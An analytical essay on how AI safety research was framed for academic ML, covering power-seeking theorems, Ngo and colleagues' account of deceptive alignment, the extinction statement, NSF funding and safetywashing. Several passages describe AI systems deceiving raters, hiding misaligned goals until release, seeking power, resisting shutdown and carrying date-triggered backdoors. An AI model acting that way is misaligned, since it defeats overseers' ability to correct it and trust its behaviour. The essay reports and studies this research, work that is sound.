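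Suppose an agent in a corridor must settle permanently in one of three rooms. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to a choice of the other two. If one room has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, there are three possible arrangements, and in two of them the agent should turn right. The best room is more likely to be on the right, so the agent has a reason to turn right even if it doesn't value having options.

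The proof generalises this by swapping rewards. For any goal that makes the left door best, exchanging the left room's reward with that of a particular room on the right makes the right door best. Every goal that makes the left door best therefore has a counterpart that makes the right door best, but some goals that make the right door best have no counterpart.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many goals:

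POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent could collect from s onwards, and E is the average over goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent behind the left door has a power of 1/2. An agent behind the right door can take the larger of two such numbers, so its power is 2/3.

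This matters for safety because of shutdown. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, while a running agent can usually end up in many different states. In a toy world with 1,000 equally reachable final states, one of which is "off", "off" would be the best state for about one in 1,000 random goals. Turner and colleagues give the example of a Pac-Man player who can go left into a ghost, which ends the game, or go in other directions, which leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

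"Most" here means a majority of goals when every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't choose goals at random. The theorems also assume an agent that sees the whole state of its world and acts perfectly. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also cautioned that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

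Their measure improves on empowerment, the quantity that Amodei and colleagues had considered in 2016. Empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how far ahead to look, and it can rate two positions as equal even when one gives an agent more control over what happens along the way. But the new measure would still fail the 2016 test of the button that cuts power to a million homes, because if rewards are independent random numbers, a choice between two outcomes adds the same power whether it affects one lamp or a million homes.

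Turner later severely criticized this line of work. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post on the same theory, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post misrepresented rewards by treating them as what the agent pursues. In actual training, rewards adjust a model's weights, and the model may come to pursue something else or nothing in particular.

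Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2022. It dropped the assumption of perfect agents and covers many ways of making decisions, including random ones. Turner and Tadepalli found that decision-makers need only be "retargetable" to tend to seek power, which roughly means that changing some setting, such as their goal, can redirect them towards different outcomes.

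NeurIPS accepted two papers with "Seek Power" in their titles, so the word "power" alone is unlikely to have kept research out. But both papers contained theorems, which referees can check whatever they think of the motivation. The 2021 agenda mostly asked for research that nobody had done yet, so a referee who disliked the subject would have found it easier to dismiss.

### Power-seeking in text games

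The theorems did not establish what trained models would do. In 2023 Pan and colleagues, from the circle around Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety, released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tests how language models behave in text-based social settings. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) reports that Pan and colleagues found the most power-seeking actions in models fine-tuned to maximise in-game reward.

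The result is relevant to instrumental convergence because the pressure to gain power came from an ordinary objective, a game's reward. Researchers can also use a benchmark to test whether a proposed remedy makes such actions less frequent, which they can't do with a theorem about perfect agents.

However, a model that seizes a throne in a game because the story rewards it may have learned only how such stories work. Power within a game is also limited, because no move can stop the researchers from ending the game. A low score for power-seeking would not rule out a treacherous turn either, since a model might have reason to hide the tendency from testers.

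Ethan Perez and colleagues had asked models questions instead of watching them play a game. According to Ngo and colleagues, larger models and those with more reinforcement learning expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. This is weaker evidence than behaviour in a game, since a model can repeat what people have written about AI without acting on it. Still, by 2023 researchers could measure tendencies that the 2021 agenda had only suggested they look for.

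### The argument that Ngo took to ICLR

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann focus on deception and power-seeking in their paper, which appeared at ICLR in 2024. Ngo, who had written the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, was at OpenAI, and Chan was at UC Berkeley. They describe how a model could become dangerous through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.

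Human raters can mistakenly reward behavior that only looks correct. In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping and earned high ratings. Ngo and colleagues use the term "situational awareness" for a model's ability to use knowledge about its own training and circumstances. A model with this ability might behave as intended almost always and exploit the raters only where they were unlikely to notice.

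Training might also give the model a goal that its developers did not intend. In another toy experiment, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed a key for each. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them always helped. When researchers later made keys plentiful, the agent still collected far more than it could use.

Such a model might then pretend to share its developers' goals, which Ngo and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Their example comes from Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2021 agenda. Suppose that training rewards action A but the model's own goal favours action B. A short-sighted model does B immediately, and training changes it until it does A. A far-sighted model does A throughout training, so its goal changes little, and it switches to B after release.

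A rough comparison shows when patience would pay. Let k be the number of times the model could do B before training changed it, and D the number of times it could do B after release. Waiting is better for its goal if

D > k

A widely used product might act billions of times, so D could be enormous. But the comparison only matters if the model has goals for what happens after training and can detect when training is over.

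This account restores a motive for deception that the 2021 agenda had left out: protecting the model's goal from change. High ratings make training less likely to alter the goal, and they lead people to trust and deploy the model.

The step from a wrong goal to a dangerous one is the weakest part of the argument. Ngo and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but they admit that survival helps a coffee-fetching robot only until the coffee arrives. Their argument therefore requires AI systems to have goals with a much wider scope. One reason they give for expecting such goals is that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. This suggests that models learn general concepts, but a model could follow instructions in every language without having goals on a scale that threatened humanity.

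### What changed on the way to publication

Ngo (2022) wrote the first draft of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* alone. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where it also appeared in August 2022, Ngo described it as a report that "translates previous arguments about misalignment into the context of deep learning". This was the same kind of project as the Berkeley agenda, but Ngo used "AGI" from the first lines and argued that AGIs might threaten humanity's survival. When a later version was submitted to one conference, the chair reportedly overruled favourable reviewers and rejected it as too speculative.

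| | Draft of August 2022 | ICLR version of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the claim | AGIs "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals | AGIs "could" learn deception, misaligned goals and power-seeking |
| Structure | Three phases in the training of one AGI | Three properties, each with evidence from deep learning |
| Evidence on situational awareness | Mostly argument, with a few examples | Adds tests of GPT-4 |
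| How AGIs might gain power | In the main text | In an appendix |
| Presentation | One researcher's report | A position paper about "hypothetical AGI systems" |

Ngo had already dropped some forum vocabulary in a 2022 draft. In a footnote, Ngo avoids "mesa-optimizers", a term from the literature on inner optimization, for simplicity. The draft keeps the idea by distinguishing a model's goals from the reward used to train it. Ngo and colleagues later called these goals "internally-represented goals" and defined them as outcomes that a model represents and consistently chooses its actions to bring about. Unlike the "intrasystem goals" of the 2021 agenda, this wording also keeps the mechanism of inner optimization.

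The added evidence is useful but limited. GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of questions about its own architecture and training. It could also tell with perfect accuracy whether news articles might have been in its training data, partly by checking them against its knowledge cutoff date. A model waiting until release to misbehave would need a similar skill. But Ngo and colleagues point out that the second test covered only the early stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Neither test shows that a model would use such knowledge against its overseers.

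Ngo and colleagues also added a section defending "pre-formal" analysis. They argued that waiting for formal theories or clean observations could be dangerous, because researchers cannot yet verify how neural networks will behave and new abilities can appear with little warning. MIRI had defended reasoning about hypothetical machines on similar grounds, but Ngo and colleagues tied most steps of their argument to experiments on existing models, so a referee who doubted the conclusion could still examine the steps.

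Extinction received less attention than deception and power-seeking. The conference version says that earlier writers feared accidents large enough to threaten human civilisation, and it calls deploying power-seeking AGIs an unacceptable risk. But its main text doesn't contain "extinction" or "existential", and its account of how AGIs might gain control is in the appendix. In another version, which cites work from 2024, Ngo and two co-authors keep that account in the main text. They describe AI assistants gradually taking over large companies' decisions and AGIs designing new weapons, and call the result "an existential threat to humanity".

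The published paper supports only part of the charge against academic framing. It is more cautious than the earlier version and moves the takeover scenarios out of the main argument into an appendix, but it still explains why a model might deceive people and seek power. Conference papers have page limits, so the move may reflect a shortage of space as much as a wish to placate referees.

### Twenty-two words on extinction

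In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made extinction the focus of its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single 22-word sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two years earlier, Hendrycks and his co-authors had discussed "permanent catastrophes" only in an appendix.

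The best-known academic signatories were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research had helped create modern deep learning. Other professors and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement for forum readers. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatures from executives, researchers and engineers working in AI. The Center for AI Safety checked the names by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

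In a preamble, CAIS wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them. Common knowledge means that people know others are worried, and know that the others know it too. Bensinger had described much the same problem in 2022. The forum announcement also expressed a hope of bringing existential risk "further into the overton window".

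Bensinger had asked researchers to speak out individually. CAIS instead collected the names first and published them together, so nobody had to be the only person in a department talking about extinction. This approach also fit the survey evidence that many researchers gave extinction a real probability, although few raised it unprompted.

The one-sentence statement mentions neither deception nor power-seeking and does not explain how AI might kill everyone. People could sign it whether they feared engineered pandemics or a treacherous turn, and whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. Unlike the 2021 agenda, which described many of the technical problems but hid what Hendrycks thought was at stake, the statement is explicit about the stakes but includes no problem for researchers to work on.

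The list of signatories does not show what the whole field believed, because people who disagreed had nothing to sign. It does show a change among academics. In 2021 Hendrycks had expected talk of existential risk to provoke "needless dismissiveness" among them, but by 2023 some of the most respected were willing to sign a public statement about it. ChatGPT had come out in between, so the change does not show that his earlier caution was unnecessary or that it worked.

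### Hendrycks's vocabulary after the statement

A month later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside released *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). It defines existential risk early on, giving extinction as the most obvious example and a permanent dystopia as another. This discussion is in the main text, rather than in an appendix or a newsletter for another audience.

The overview sorts the dangers by cause.

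| Source of risk | Kind of cause | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | People use AI to do harm |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Competition pushes developers to deploy unsafe systems |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Complex systems and organisations produce accidents |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | People lose control of the AI systems themselves |

Much of the 2021 approach survives in this list. The story of Boeing and the 737 MAX would fit under competition or organisations, and the overview still uses the principles of risk management to justify acting early. It also describes how small, concrete examples of each risk might escalate, which connects technical faults to the fate of humanity in a way the agenda's main text had not. But deceptive and power-seeking systems belong mainly to the fourth source, so a reader could accept most of the overview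 without believing that AI systems will ever have dangerous aims of their own.

By 2025 Hendrycks was using words that the agenda had carefully avoided. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites research on verifying international AI agreements, using hardware features to control chip exports, and monitoring nuclear material. These are the concerns of governments, and policymakers do not share conference referees' preferences about wording. The title is therefore better evidence of how far Hendrycks's own vocabulary had moved than of what ML researchers would accept.

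*A Definition of AGI* (2025), of which Hendrycks is the first author, is closer to the original problem and uses a term he had avoided in 2021. It draws on psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, including work on the *g* factor, a statistical measure of general intelligence. The paper treats AGI as something to define and measure, much as Hendrycks and Woodside had recommended for safety problems.

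### Scheming, deception and sabotage as ordinary terms

Other authors also wrote more freely by 2025. Bengio and colleagues titled a paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a long survey of dangers from AI, has sections headed "Deception", "Power Seeking" and "Treacherous Turn". It also has sections headed "Value lock-in" and "Enfeeblement", two of the eight hazards that Hendrycks and Mazeika had listed for ML researchers in 2022. By then authors could use terms from the forums alongside terms from the Berkeley papers without explaining which audience each was for.

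*The AI Risk Spectrum* places deception and power-seeking among "dangerous capabilities", and the treacherous turn among "misalignment risks". The 2021 agenda had also classed deception as a hazardous capability. A capability test can show that a model is able to mislead someone when a tester tells it to, but people on the forums worried that a model would choose to mislead people for reasons of its own. Developers need to know about both, but the ability can be much easier to test for, because the tester supplies the motive.

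The old fear of losing control of AI, a passing concern in the main text of the 2021 agenda, had also become part of the routine testing that AI companies do before they release a model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists three risks that the leading companies usually base their capability assessments on: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and "sudden loss of control". It gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm.

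The words "scheming" and "sabotage" also became common in laboratory reports, such as the Apollo Research and Anthropic papers on the MIT group's reading list. "Scheming" usually means that an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and "sabotage" means that it deliberately undermines its assigned work or people's oversight of it. Forum writers had discussed both behaviours for years under other names.

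In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well in what looked like training and badly in what looked like deployment, using the calendar date to signal which was which. Ngo and co-authors report that the bad behaviour often survived safety training in the largest models. Hubinger had helped introduce the theory of inner optimization, and the experiment tested one of its predictions by planting a trigger in the models, much like a trojan.

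The behaviour's survival shows that developers cannot assume safety training would remove it, which was a large part of the old fear about treacherous turns. But researchers had planted the behaviour, as in the Trojan Detection Challenge, so the result does not show that ordinary training would produce it. Apollo's work on scheming addresses that gap by testing models that nobody had trained to deceive. Testers still have to invent situations in which deception would help the model, so a positive result shows that the model can scheme under those conditions, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

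## How far universities took up ML safety, and which parts

Hendrycks and his co-authors aimed the 2021 agenda at academic ML researchers, a much larger group than the researchers at company laboratories, who by 2025 were writing openly about scheming and sabotage. Grants and published papers are a better measure of the agenda's effect on academics than citations, since an author can cite it for a definition and carry on with the same work. By that measure, universities seem to have done a lot of work on robustness and monitoring, less on alignment, and very little on power-seeking or extinction.

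### Twenty million dollars for safe learning

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that learn. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered grants of up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years for projects that also tested their methods on a working system.

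Two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, were partners in the programme. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million, a quarter of the budget, and filed it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". NSF's description of the programme is closer to the language of the 2021 agenda. In it, NSF asks for systems that are robust to extreme events, ways to monitor them for "unknown unknowns", and methods of inspecting a model's internal logic. NSF also lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the behaviours to prevent, which is a fair definition of misalignment, though it doesn't use the word. The description does not mention deception, power-seeking or extinction.

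NSF put more weight on guarantees than Hendrycks and his co-authors had. Applicants had to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which their definition would hold, and explain how they would show that a system met it. A team working on delivery drones might specify how close a drone may come to a person and in what winds. These requirements suit engineers who already study the control of machines, but a specification is much harder to write for a model that might deceive its testers.

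NSF ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, which excluded adversarial robustness, half of the agenda's first area. It also ruled out proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, the announcement for forum readers, presented this second rule as a ban on research with high capabilities externalities. A commenter replied with a narrower reading, which fits NSF's wording better. On that reading, the rule excluded work that made a system safer only by making it more competent, but not work that improved safety directly, even if the resulting insights were more useful for building stronger systems.

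In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. NSF's short summaries are enough to sort the projects roughly by the areas of the 2021 agenda.

| Area | Projects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | Power systems in rare events; crash scenarios for self-driving cars; machines that adapt to unknown obstacles |
| Monitoring | 2 | Detecting unfamiliar data; supervising robots and intervening |
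| Alignment | 2 | Keeping generative AI to its intended behaviour; enforcing constraints on what it generates |
| Systemic safety | 0 | |
| No clear place | 4 | Learning within safety limits (three projects); assessing the safety of autonomous systems |

The three projects on learning within safety limits resemble "safe exploration" from the 2016 accidents paper. An agent can respect a speed limit and still pursue the wrong goal, so these projects count as alignment only if alignment is defined as staying within set limits. None of the 11 summaries mentions deception, power-seeking or extinction, although a Harvard project on generative AI has "Near and Long Term" in its title.

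In October 2024, Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reported a similar grant of $400,000 from the programme for work that combines control theory with reinforcement learning. The article's examples include a drone that must stay on course in strong wind and avoid telephone poles.

NSF has archived the programme, whose last deadline was in January 2024. In June 2026 NSF returned to some of the same subjects with DARPA, the US military's research agency. In DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the two agencies invited universities to work on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, the last of which NSF had excluded three years earlier. The agencies were following the US government's AI Action Plan, which had called for a programme on these subjects, as DARPA (2026) notes in a report on AI Forge's research challenges.

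The agencies justify AI Forge on grounds of national security, and their announcement does not contain the word "safety". But one of AI Forge's aims is to prepare for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", which is closer to the old fear of losing control of AI than anything in NSF's 2023 description. The agencies also sought applicants on LessWrong, through *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. The AI Forge website lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so it is evidence of universities' interest but not yet of their research.

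### What peer-reviewed safety papers are about

Grants show what one agency chose to support. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked at what researchers had published. They searched two large databases of academic papers for work that combined a term such as "machine learning", a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word related to designing, training, running or removing a system. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by tracing citations from 11 influential works, including the 2016 accidents paper.

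They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not clearly give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383, about one in seven. The table lists the risks these papers addressed, from most to least common, and the part of the 2021 agenda closest to each.

| Risk | Examples | Closest area |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Wrong labels, corrupted inputs | Robustness |
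| Lack of monitoring | Models nobody can interpret, privacy violations | Monitoring |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, models that are slow to retrain | Partly alignment |
| Lack of control enforcement | Goals that conflict with human preferences, inner optimization | Alignment, systemic safety |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break constraints while learning | Partly alignment |
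| Adversarial attacks | Misleading inputs, poisoned data, backdoors | Robustness, monitoring |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change over time | Robustness |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that resist correction or tamper with their rewards | Alignment |

The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the last and smallest group. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), an article for a general audience, adds that only a "very small fraction" of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce a risk.

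The search may explain part of this ranking. "Robust" is an ordinary word in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data, so a search for it will find many papers on noise and outliers, including some by researchers who had never heard of the Berkeley agenda. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out forum posts and most work without peer review, and they ended their search on 1 November 2023, before most of the experiments on deceptive language models. They acknowledge these limits. The review is good evidence that many academics worked on the safety of present systems, but it cannot show how many took up the subject because of the agenda.

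*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a larger study by the same two researchers, gives a different impression. It adds 1,397 papers, dating up to July 2025, to the original 383. The new papers came from individual researchers and a list of organisations that included Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and the machine-learning safety workshops at NeurIPS. The study compares the resulting 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 from two AI ethics conferences. Ethics researchers concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI's capabilities. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

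Some of the difference between the two studies may come from changes in the field after 2023. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also added organisations that existed largely because of concern about advanced AI, so they were bound to find more of that concern. The choice of organisations to study can therefore support a description of "safety research" as either routine engineering or preparation for catastrophe.

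The larger study also relied on titles and abstracts. This is reasonable for thousands of papers, but it would miss the existential-risk analyses that some researchers put in their appendices, as well as the importance ratings in the appendix of the 2021 agenda. If researchers had learned to discuss extinction discreetly, the study would understate the field's concern about it.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

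A paper can also have "safety" in its title but mainly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happened. The researchers were mostly from the Center for AI Safety, and Hendrycks, who contributed the idea, was the last author. They define safetywashing as presenting work as safety research when it does no more for safety than for a system's other properties.

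They first gave each model a general capabilities score. They put the results of m models on b ordinary tests, such as mathematics and medical questions, into a table B with m rows and b columns, and rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighting of the tests that makes the models' combined scores differ as much as possible. If PC₁ is that set of weights, the score of model i is

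capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

For 26 chat models and 12 tests, this one number captured about 71% of the variation in results. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 and safety ranks 1, 2, 4 and 3, then Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical.

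Higher scores in the table below always mean a safer result. Capability is measured as accuracy on ordinary photographs for ImageNet-A and on a general-knowledge test for calibration error.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognising photographs that confuse classifiers | 97.9% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
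| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Avoiding power-seeking in text games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

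The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the first five safety benchmarks are capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability and the computing power used in training.

Hendrycks had helped create two of the benchmarks with the worst results, ETHICS and ImageNet-A. ETHICS was close to the agenda's proposal to test models on ethical dilemmas, but it measures moral knowledge rather than moral behaviour, a distinction the agenda makes in its remark about sociopaths.

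Calibration shows how much the choice of measure matters. One common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and a refinement term. For a model with constant confidence c that is right with probability p, these are (p − c)² and p(1 − p). A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24, while one that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time scores 0 + 0.0475. Lower is better, so the second model appears safer, although both are perfectly calibrated. On language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error alone.

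When a safety benchmark correlates with capability, a university team could advertise progress on safety after only testing a larger model. Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one incentive for this, along with companies' public relations and a habit of treating anything by a famous safety researcher as safety research. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. This extends Hendrycks and Woodside's 2022 advice, which was mostly about individual methods, to the benchmarks used to measure progress.

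A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with general capability. A medical chatbot that repeats fewer misconceptions will harm fewer patients, even if the improvement comes from general capability. But a high correlation suggests that developers will probably make the improvement anyway, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. An irrelevant measure, such as the number of letters in a model's name, might also have no correlation with capability.

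More capable models tended to rank worse for power-seeking in MACHIAVELLI, but their scores differed little, so this is weak evidence of a growing danger. The study leaves out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans, which had no well-established benchmarks. These include two of the three monitoring problems that the 2021 agenda rated most important for preventing a permanent catastrophe.

Ren and colleagues also criticize much of the reasoning that Hendrycks had restated for ML researchers. They call alignment theory, which works back from large risks to research problems, a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding ML safety research. Their list of dubious arguments includes the claim that learned goals need adversarial robustness because agents will search for errors in them. That claim had been the agenda's best link between alignment and ordinary ML. Hendrycks wrote these passages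 himself. He objected that researchers cannot use arguments of this kind to determine whether a benchmark measures something distinct from capability, though he did not say that the argument was false.

In 2021 Hendrycks and his co-authors defined ML safety by its aim. Ren and colleagues changed the meaning of the label in 2024 by defining AI safety as a set of research goals that experiments can separate from general progress in AI. Their test identifies capability research labeled as safety, but it does not distinguish a catastrophe from a smaller harm. Several social bias benchmarks pass the test, while benchmarks based on human preferences, the usual measure of alignment, fail it.

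### How much the label should cover

One of the main questions in *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, is whether research on bias belongs under "AI safety". They defend their Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. They compare it with a Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field mainly to disasters from future systems, and an Engineering Conception, which limits it to the methods of safety engineering.

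Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge these definitions by whether they explain why the field's familiar topics belong together and whether using them helps reduce harm. They note that a philosopher's argument about whether agents have reason to seek power looks nothing like a method for detecting anomalies, but the two share the aim of preventing harm. Under the Engineering Conception, the anomaly detection method would count as part of the field, but the philosopher's argument would not, nor would Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence or proposals to license powerful models.

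The second purpose concerns who gets money and influence. If funders and politicians think of safety as the prevention of catastrophe, they may ignore researchers who could reduce other harms, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want funders and politicians to judge each project on its merits. Their definition still excludes work whose main goal is something other than preventing harm, such as justice for people an algorithm has already wronged, or new forms of political representation.

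The two philosophers cite the 2021 agenda's emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks" as an example of a definition that emphasises catastrophe. They think this gave catastrophe too much prominence, while critics of the rebranding think the agenda hid its concern with extinction. Both can be right, because readers who know the forum literature will recognise "long-tail" as a reference to very large disasters and other readers may not.

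Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also favour breadth. They argue that if safety means preventing extinction, researchers who doubt that risk may feel unwelcome and may even resist useful safety measures. Hendrycks had a similar reason for writing the agenda as he did, but he wanted a broad field so that more people would reduce existential risk, while Kasirzadeh considers that risk a legitimate subject but does not want it to be the test of what matters.

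Critics of a broad label usually complain that it lets ordinary robustness work count as work on preventing catastrophe. Suppose a university reports that its safety papers have risen from 100 to 1,000, and 950 of them are about mislabelled data. The papers may all be useful, but someone worried about deceptive AI could wrongly conclude that many more people were working on that problem. Hobbhahn had met many academics who did want to call their existing topic "safety".

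This complaint is a good argument against measuring protection from catastrophe by the size of the field, but it does not show that work on mislabelled data is outside the field. Medicine includes both dermatology and pandemic preparedness, and the number of doctors in a country is a poor measure of its readiness for a pandemic. A broad definition of safety does little damage if researchers also state which harm they are trying to reduce and how. Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked for roughly that in their X-Risk Sheets. NSF required applicants to explain in plain language what they meant by safety and why it was critical to their system, but did not ask how the work related to catastrophe.

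A project's stated aim is also a weak test of whether it is safety research, because authors can easily claim one. Both the Safety Conception and the 2021 agenda's definition depend on what researchers are trying to do. Ren and colleagues instead calculate what a benchmark measures, whatever its authors intended. The two approaches work better together, because reviewers can then consider both which harm a project is meant to reduce and whether its results show anything beyond a more capable model.

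### Language models or a new name

Where universities did take up these subjects, the Berkeley researchers' change of vocabulary may not have been the reason. Krueger credits large language models, a technological change rather than a cultural one. In Krueger's account, safety had become a respectable topic at ML conferences by about 2016, but most researchers remained politely uninterested until the whole field saw from language models that the problems were real.

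Ngo (2026), who had translated the case for misalignment into the terms of deep learning, argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that forum concepts spread because they described language models better than the older concepts of ML did. ML researchers used to think of an AI system's goal as a reward function that somebody had written down. Neither the idea of giving a system an instruction in English nor the idea of situational awareness fit that view. Then people began using models that followed instructions and could state facts about their own training.

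On this view, translating alignment ideas into ML terms was mostly wasted effort. Ngo now thinks much less of the deep learning paper, and thinks Open Philanthropy and others made a significant mistake by pushing alignment researchers to engage with ML concepts. Adapting an idea for ML researchers could also distort it. Ngo's example is the term "goal misgeneralization", which implies that there is one correct way for a model to extend its goal to new situations and that the model has failed to find it. Ngo thinks the real difficulty is that "correct" has no clear meaning in those situations.

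Ngo acknowledges that mainstream ML researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise, and that putting the idea of "out-of-context reasoning" into ML terms seems to have led to interesting experiments. His argument is mainly about the quality of ideas, but Hendrycks wanted thousands of people to work on safety, and a slightly distorted concept might still attract them. If Ngo is right, though, many would have started working on safety anyway once they had used a language model.

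Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of safety papers had been rising since 2016, which they attribute partly to the spread of deep learning. The rise began before both the 2021 ML safety agenda and the 2022 release of ChatGPT, though either could have accelerated it.

NSF's programme gives more support to the view that deliberate persuasion led universities to take up ML safety. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* reports that the call followed "a year of negotiation", so talks began around February 2022. ChatGPT cannot have prompted them, because it was released in November 2022, although one grantee, the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, presented the programme against the background of that release. GPT-3, available since 2020, might have prompted the talks, and so might the prospect of private money. The announcement calls Open Philanthropy's support essential,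 so the programme is as much evidence for the effect of a $5 million grant as for that of the name "ML safety".

The projects NSF chose do not fit the language-model explanation well either. Applications for the first round were due in late May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, but only two of the 11 winners were clearly about generative AI. Most were about robots, vehicles, power systems or learning methods that researchers had studied for years. NSF's demand for guarantees may have favoured such projects, and the new programme may have attracted researchers who already had suitable work under way.

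Measuring how fast different topics grew as a share of all ML papers could separate the explanations. The topics would need to be sorted by whether they were among the agenda's twelve problems and by whether language models had made them easier to see.

| | Language models made it easier to see | They made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Among the twelve problems | Dishonest answers | Anomaly detection in images |
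| Not among them | Situational awareness | Safe exploration by robots |

Let G be a topic's growth, with A for topics in the agenda, L for topics that language models made easier to see, and 0 for topics with neither advantage. Then

effect of the agenda ≈ G(A) − G(0)

effect of language models ≈ G(L) − G(0)

If research on anomaly detection in images grew by 40% and research on safe exploration by 30%, the agenda could account for at most ten percentage points of the growth. The comparison would need several topics in each group and data from well before 2021, because Hendrycks and his co-authors chose problems they already considered promising. Data on growth between October 2021 and November 2022 would be especially useful, since that period came after the agenda and before ChatGPT.

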